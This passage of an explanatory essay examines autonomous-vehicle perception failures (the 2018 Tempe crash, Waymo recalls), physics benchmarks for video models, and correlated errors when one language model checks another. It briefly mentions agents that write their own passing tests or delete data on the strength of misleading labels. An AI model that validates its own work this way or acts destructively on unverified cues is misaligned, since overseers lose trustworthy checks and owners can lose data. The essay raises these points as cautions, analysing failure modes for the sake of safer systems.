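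Driving was the right answer in all of these trials, so a prompt that made the model always recommend driving would have scored just as well. Li and colleagues tested for this with their paired questions. They tried three prompts on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved the model's ability to distinguish the two versions of a question, by 4 points. A fourth prompt asked the model to imagine that the most obvious resource was missing. It made DeepSeek R1 choose the cautious action 31 points more often when caution was unnecessary.

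Wu and colleagues found that telling models to check whether a task is feasible greatly increased correct refusals. But every request they tested was impossible, so the result doesn't show whether the models would also refuse feasible requests more often.

### Labels and status messages

Misplaced trust in familiar text could do more harm when an agent can change files or run programs. A folder named "old_backup" usually holds files nobody needs, and the message "backup complete" usually means a backup exists. An agent that relies on either could delete the only copy of something important. The simulated drone made a similar error when it landed on a debris-covered roof because of a "Safe to land" sign. An attacker had put up that sign, but an outdated label or a faulty program can be just as misleading. The error rates for riddles and pictures do not show how often agents make such mistakes,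 because answering questions is a different task from managing files.

A check helps most if it examines the files themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one backup in 100 fails and that half of the failed ones still produce the message "backup complete". After the agent sees this message, the chance that the backup is bad is 1 in 200. If the agent then restores a few files as a test, and the test catches nine out of ten bad backups, a successful test lowers the chance to about 1 in 2,000. If the agent is instead asked whether it is sure, and only rereads the message, the chance stays at 1 in 200.

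## Missing world model or missing redundancy?

An agent that sees the message "backup complete" can restore a few files as a second measurement of whether the backup worked. If it knew more about how backups fail, it might not trust the message at all. Either change could save the files, and the same choice comes up with cars.

One explanation for the failures of perception systems is that they lack a world model. They don't predict how a scene should look or move, so a misleading cue goes unchallenged. The other explanation is that they lack redundancy, so that when one channel is wrong, no other channel makes up for it. An experiment that varies the software and the sensors separately could distinguish the two:

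| | Original software | Better software |
|---|---|---|
| Original sensors | The system fails | It succeeds if a world model was missing |
| Independent channel added | It succeeds if redundancy was missing | It should succeed either way |

If the system lacks a world model, errors of interpretation should persist even with extra sensors, because the software can misinterpret the new data too. New software should not help much if the system lacks redundancy, because it cannot recover a fact the sensors never recorded.

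"Channel" here means the whole route from a measurement to the brakes. A lidar that feeds the same program as the camera adds a sensor but not a separate channel, because a fault in that program can spoil both readings.

Nobody has tried all four combinations on a painted wall. Newer Teslas stopped for the wall with only cameras, which favours the software explanation, but their cameras and computers had changed too. The investigation of a fatal crash in 2018 came closer to testing all four.

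### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 with a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. Uber's software was driving it at about 45 miles an hour, and a human operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency.

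According to the NTSB, the radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away. Uber's software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, enough to stop the car in 28 metres. The woman became visible in the forward camera's video only about 2 seconds before the impact, well after the radar and lidar had detected her.

The software wasted that time because of how it predicted movement. It sorted each object into a class, such as vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted a path from the object's earlier positions and a goal suggested by its class, such as following the lane. Whenever the class changed, the software ignored the earlier positions and started again. It treated every object classed as "other" as stationary.

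| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
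| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but the software treated her as a new object with no history each time it changed her classification. This interpretation was physically inconsistent because it ignored that objects persist. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. A much simpler program that recorded her positions without classifying her would have had evidence that she was moving sideways into the car's lane.

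The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to guard against false alarms, and it relied on the operator to step in. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds.

After the delay, the software could not avoid the crash within its braking limit, and it was designed not to brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour. It had been about 22 metres away when the software detected the emergency, so braking at the software's limit from that moment would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 miles an hour.

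Simulations tested both kinds of fix. The XC90 came with Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's software drove. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with it on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018, after it had begun making changes. The new software avoided the crash. It recognized her as a pedestrian 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

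Both companies had a stake in these results. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and Uber's engineers knew exactly which crash their software had to avoid. Still, the changes address faults that the investigation documented, so either one would probably have saved the woman. The crash therefore fits both explanations. It also shows that three kinds of sensor do not provide enough redundancy when one program interprets all of them.

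The companies switched off Volvo's system because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's radars and the brakes had no way to prioritize between commands from the two systems. This was a real example of the sensor contention that Musk warned about, but by December 2018 Uber had changed the frequency of its radars and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority in which circumstances.

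### A towed pickup, gates and chains

Waymo's cars also combine cameras, lidar and radar, but two of them hit the same pickup truck within minutes in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) reports that a tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards, at an angle, so that it stretched across a turn lane and a traffic lane. The tow truck drove on after the first collision, and the second Waymo car then hit the pickup. Nobody was hurt.

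Waymo says a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup led its software to predict the pickup's movement incorrectly. The company doesn't explain the error further, but the software plausibly expected the pickup to travel roughly the way it was facing. That cue works well for almost every vehicle, but not for one being towed. Waymo started installing a software fix nine days later and had updated the whole fleet by 12 January 2024.

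The second collision illustrates common-cause failure. The cars had separate sensors but ran the same software, so the second was no more likely than the first to predict the pickup's path correctly.

Waymo's cars have also run into gates, chains across driveways and similar barriers. The company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025), filed with NHTSA, covers 1,212 vehicles. NHTSA had asked about seven such collisions that happened between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo told it about nine more, the last in December 2024. None of the 16 injured anyone.

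The cause is less clear here than with the pickup. Waymo attributes the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the software responded. The first is plausible for a thin chain, because most of a lidar's beams could miss it. The second would be an error of interpretation, such as detecting the chain but treating it as harmless.

Waymo's only remedy was new software, which it finished installing in December 2024. The company says the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions but gives no rates from before and after.

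### Placing the cases

The next table shows what each kind of fix did, or probably would have done, in the best-documented cases.

| Case | Original sensors | Better software, same sensors | Independent channel, same driving software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road painted on a wall | Cameras | Newer Teslas stopped, but their cameras were new too | Untested on the same car; lidar can measure the wall |
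| Pedestrian hidden by dust | Cameras | The car could slow down but not detect the person | Lidar detected the person |
| Tempe | Cameras, lidar, radar | Avoided the crash in Uber's simulation | Avoided it in 17 of Volvo's 20 simulations |
| Towed pickup | Cameras, lidar, radar | Waymo's chosen remedy | Untested |
| Gates and chains | Cameras, lidar, radar | Fewer collisions, according to Waymo | Untested |

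The dust storm is the clearest case of missing redundancy, because the camera image contained almost nothing to interpret. The clearest case of a missing world model is the towed pickup, since Waymo attributes the collisions to a wrong prediction of where it would go next. Another sensor feeding the same prediction software would only have measured the pickup's position again.

The last two rows may make software look more important than it is. A company can update its whole fleet's software within weeks, but new sensors take much longer to design and install, so it will usually try software first. A successful update doesn't show that a separate emergency brake would have failed. Such a brake might well have stopped for the pickup, as Volvo's did for the pedestrian in most of the simulations.

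### Telling possible events from impossible ones

If the missing part is a world model, it matters how well current models understand ordinary physics. Researchers often test this with a method from infant psychology, which relies on babies looking longer at events that violate their expectations. For video models, researchers measure surprise as prediction error, the difference between what the model predicts will come next in a video and what does.

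*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,416 short computer-generated videos to test models on four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and don't pass through each other. The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by bricks, and it either rolls straight on or changes course. Rolling straight on is possible on the clear path but impossible through the bricks, so a model can't succeed by learning that one kind of movement is always wrong.

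The majority vote of three human viewers was correct for 96.4% of the videos. In 2025 the best models scored below 60%, where guessing gives 50%. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites newer scores of 77.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 74.6% for Gemini-4 Argon. If the two tests are comparable, Astra has closed slightly more than half the gap between guessing and human performance.

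Models trained only to predict video have not improved in the same way. Villar-Corrales and colleagues tested several, including their own, on *IntPhys 2*, and none did clearly better than chance.

This was surprising because such models had done extremely well on the original IntPhys test, with one, V-JEPA, scoring 98%. Villar-Corrales and colleagues found that the original test contained a shortcut. Its makers had created each impossible video by joining the start of one computer rendering to the end of another. The noise in the two renderings differed by one or two brightness levels out of 255, so the background changed at the join. A simple detector that measured this change, and did not represent objects or movement, identified the impossible video in 99.8% of pairs.

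The team rebuilt the videos so that the noise no longer changed at the join. One version of V-JEPA 2 fell from 87.3% to 69.4%, and V-JEPA 2.1 fell from 92.4% to 64.6%. The best score on the rebuilt test was 70.8%. The models still do better than chance, so they have learned something useful, but much of their apparent understanding of physics came from a surface cue that people can't see.

Models may also use other shortcuts. *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* points out that a teleporting object also produces an unusual pattern of motion in the image. A model could react to that pattern without representing the object.

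Villar-Corrales and colleagues also introduced a test called IntPhys-X, in which a model has to combine sight and sound. For example, it hears a drum and picks the video with the right number of strikes. People averaged 94.8% on such tasks, while the best models averaged about 65%.

The hardest task is a version of the shell game. A model first learns which sound goes with which movement of three cups, then hears a series of sounds and must work out where the ball ends up. People got 84.4% right, and no model beat chance. Tracking a hidden object as it moves is a direct test of a world model, so this result is stronger evidence of a gap than the lower scores on drums.

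Some of the difference on other tasks comes from the input. Several models receive only a few video frames per second. People's accuracy at matching sounds to events in time fell from 95.0% to 72.1% when they watched at two frames per second instead of 30. A model that understood drums perfectly would also struggle if it never received the frame in which the stick lands.

### Learned driving simulators

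Waymo and Tesla have built learned simulators that can train and test driving software on emergencies too rare or dangerous to stage. But they help only if the simulated outcome matches what would happen on the road.

The videos the companies have shown look very realistic, but that is weak evidence of accuracy. In *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026) tested general video generators, including Sora, Runway and Pika, and found that their physical understanding was "severely limited, and unrelated to visual realism". Those generators are now old, and driving simulators learn from far more driving video, so the result may not carry over to them. But it does mean that developers have to measure physical accuracy separately from picture quality.

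NVIDIA offers a family of models called Cosmos to developers of robots and self-driving cars. Bordes and colleagues tested a small 2025 version on *IntPhys 2*, where it scored 49.4%, no better than guessing.

Predictions also get worse as they reach further ahead. Villar-Corrales and colleagues trained a world model to steer a simulated agent through houses by predicting the result of each possible route. The agent reached 92% of goals two seconds away but only 1.7% of goals 5 to 10 metres away in other rooms. When the researchers replaced the model's estimates with perfect ones and kept the same planner, success on those farther goals rose to 46.5%. The model's estimates were therefore a major weakness, although the planner also needed work. A driving simulator has the same problem when it has to predict a whole junction instead of the next half second, although driving is very different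 from indoor navigation.

A carmaker could measure its simulator's accuracy by giving it the first seconds of a recorded drive and the driver's steering and braking, then comparing the generated scene with the rest of the recording. This would catch errors in ordinary traffic, but it would not test whether the simulator can predict what happens if the car does something the driver didn't do, which is its main purpose. Engineers need staged tests on a track for that, because there they can repeat the same situation with different actions.

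A simulator can also share a blind spot with the driving software it tests. If both learned from the same fleet's video, both may have learned that whatever looks like road is drivable. The simulated car could then drive through a painted wall and continue undamaged along the painted road, and the software would pass the test.

Developers could ask another model to look for impossible events in the generated video, but models are not yet very good at this. *WorldPhy* (2026) compares models' ratings of physical plausibility in robotics videos with 1,400 human ratings. Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed with the human ratings 71.1% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 66.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 61.4%.

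### Why the two explanations overlap

Arguably, a missing world model and missing redundancy are partly the same problem. Suppose a camera network classifies the road as open, but a lidar detects an echo from bumper height 40 metres ahead. The software can detect this conflict only if it can work out that an open road would not return such an echo. This requires predicting one sensor's reading from another's, which is a small part of what a world model does.

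A world model, in turn, needs new measurements to check its predictions against. Without them, it will repeat those predictions, like a model that counts four legs on a five-legged dog.

Several earlier results support this view. Illusions fooled depth networks that received several views, and printed patterns fooled camera-lidar networks whose lidar data were accurate. In both cases the second measurement was available, but the software did not use it well enough to correct the first. In Tempe, the woman's changing position contradicted every prediction that she was stationary, but the software had discarded the earlier positions it needed to detect her movement.

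Some useful forms of redundancy don't require one channel to interpret another's output. Volvo's emergency brake would have detected someone in the way and braked without comparing its readings with Uber's. But such a brake also causes needless stops.

The world model needed to detect a wall can be very small, since a few lines of geometry are enough to predict what a lidar should measure on a flat road. A learned model could cover many more situations. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested whether such a model's prediction error could serve as an alarm and found that it currently works poorly.

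One test used videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In half of the videos the ball stopped at the height of the platform, and in the other half it kept falling. Stopping is physically possible only on the platform, and falling further is possible only over the gap. The largest V-JEPA 2 model tested was given the first 12 frames and predicted the other 36. Its average error was higher when the ball stopped, both on the platform and over the gap. The model seems to have predicted that a falling ball would keep falling, whatever was underneath it.

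Hristov and colleagues then chose an error threshold on separate videos and used it as an alarm. It went off for about 69% of the possible events. From the overall accuracy they report, it must have gone off for about 77% of the impossible ones. In the terms of the odds rule, the alarm has a likelihood ratio of 77/69, or about 1.1:

| | Odds of an impossible event |
|---|---|
| Before the alarm | 1 to 1,000 |
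| After the alarm | 1.1 to 1,000 |

Such an alarm would give a car almost no useful information. Other tests with V-JEPA 2 models support this conclusion. Replacing a video with a single repeated frame raised the average error, even though nothing moved, and shifting the colours throughout a video lowered it.

The model's internal representations contain some physical information. A simple classifier that used them distinguished possible from impossible events 57.9% of the time in *IntPhys 2*, compared with about 50% for simple image statistics. But it identified changes in a video's appearance 97.7% of the time. These results come from synthetic scenes and one family of models, so a network trained for driving might do better. Its developers would have to show that its alarm responds to physical violations rather than to unusual colours or movements.

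### When language models make the same mistake

Developers can also fix language agents in either way, by switching to a better model or adding a second source of information. Many people try to add a second source by asking another language model to check the agent's work. This adds redundancy only if the two models make different mistakes.

Using a model from a different company as a checker doesn't guarantee independent errors, because language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares pairs of models on the questions both got wrong, using 349 models on one set of tests and 71 on another. The models frequently chose the same wrong answer, and more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. In an extreme case, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong,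 although the two have no publicly stated connection.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. Each of these questions had nine wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would rarely agree. But on one question all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others 36 did. Some of these questions may have the wrong answer marked as correct, which could produce this pattern. That would not explain the widespread agreement in larger comparisons.

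*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. With errors shared this often, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

The vote did worse partly because it weighted weak models the same as the best one, so correlated errors don't explain the whole difference. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but this is poor evidence of hidden knowledge in the group. If each question had four options, 15 models guessing independently would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

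A second model can still be useful as an alarm, even when a vote doesn't improve the answers. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 5% of its tasks, and a person investigates whenever a second model gives a different answer. If the second model also errs in 5% of tasks, independently of the first, both are wrong in only 0.25%. Now suppose that the second model is wrong half the time when the first one is, and that it then gives the same wrong answer in 87% of cases. The share of tasks with an unnoticed mistake is

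0.05 × 0.5 × 0.87 ≈ 2.2%

The checker still catches more than half of the mistakes, which may well justify using it. But it misses about nine times as many as a developer would expect if they assumed the two models' errors were independent. Apart from the 87%, these rates are invented, and the real ones will depend on the task. The checker is likely to miss the most where the models share a strong bias, as with altered pictures of familiar animals, because a second model will probably answer "four legs" too.

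### An independent measurement for an agent

The Colombian law study concludes that more reliable answers must come from better models or from grounding, which ties an answer to an outside source. For a legal question, the agent could retrieve the current text of the law from an official register. The model might still misread the text, but it would no longer depend on the same imperfectly memorized version as every other model.

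The best measurements don't need a language model to interpret them. A program either passes a test or fails it. A checksum, a short number computed from a file's contents, shows whether a copy matches the original. A scale in a robot's gripper can show whether a cup is full. These measurements are much closer to what lidar does for a camera than a second model's output is.

A measurement can look independent when it isn't. If an agent writes both a program and its tests, one misunderstanding of the task can lead it to write a wrong program and tests that the program passes. Tests that someone else wrote beforehand are better evidence. Similarly, an agent can't verify a supplier's account number by checking it against the invoice it arrived on. It should compare the number with the company's records from before the invoice came, which the sender of a forged invoice could not have changed.

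A model can express its interpretation of a physical scene as a program. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes the VisPhyWorld benchmark, in which a model rebuilds the scene in a video as simulator code. If the model has misjudged how a ball bounces, the simulated ball will end up in the wrong place. Ordinary software should compare the simulation with the original video, because a model that misinterpreted the scene could also misinterpret the comparison.

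Some facts are not in any file or sensor reading. An agent can check when someone last opened the folder "old_backup", how large it is and whether another copy exists. None of this shows whether the owner still wants the folder, so the agent has to ask before deleting it.
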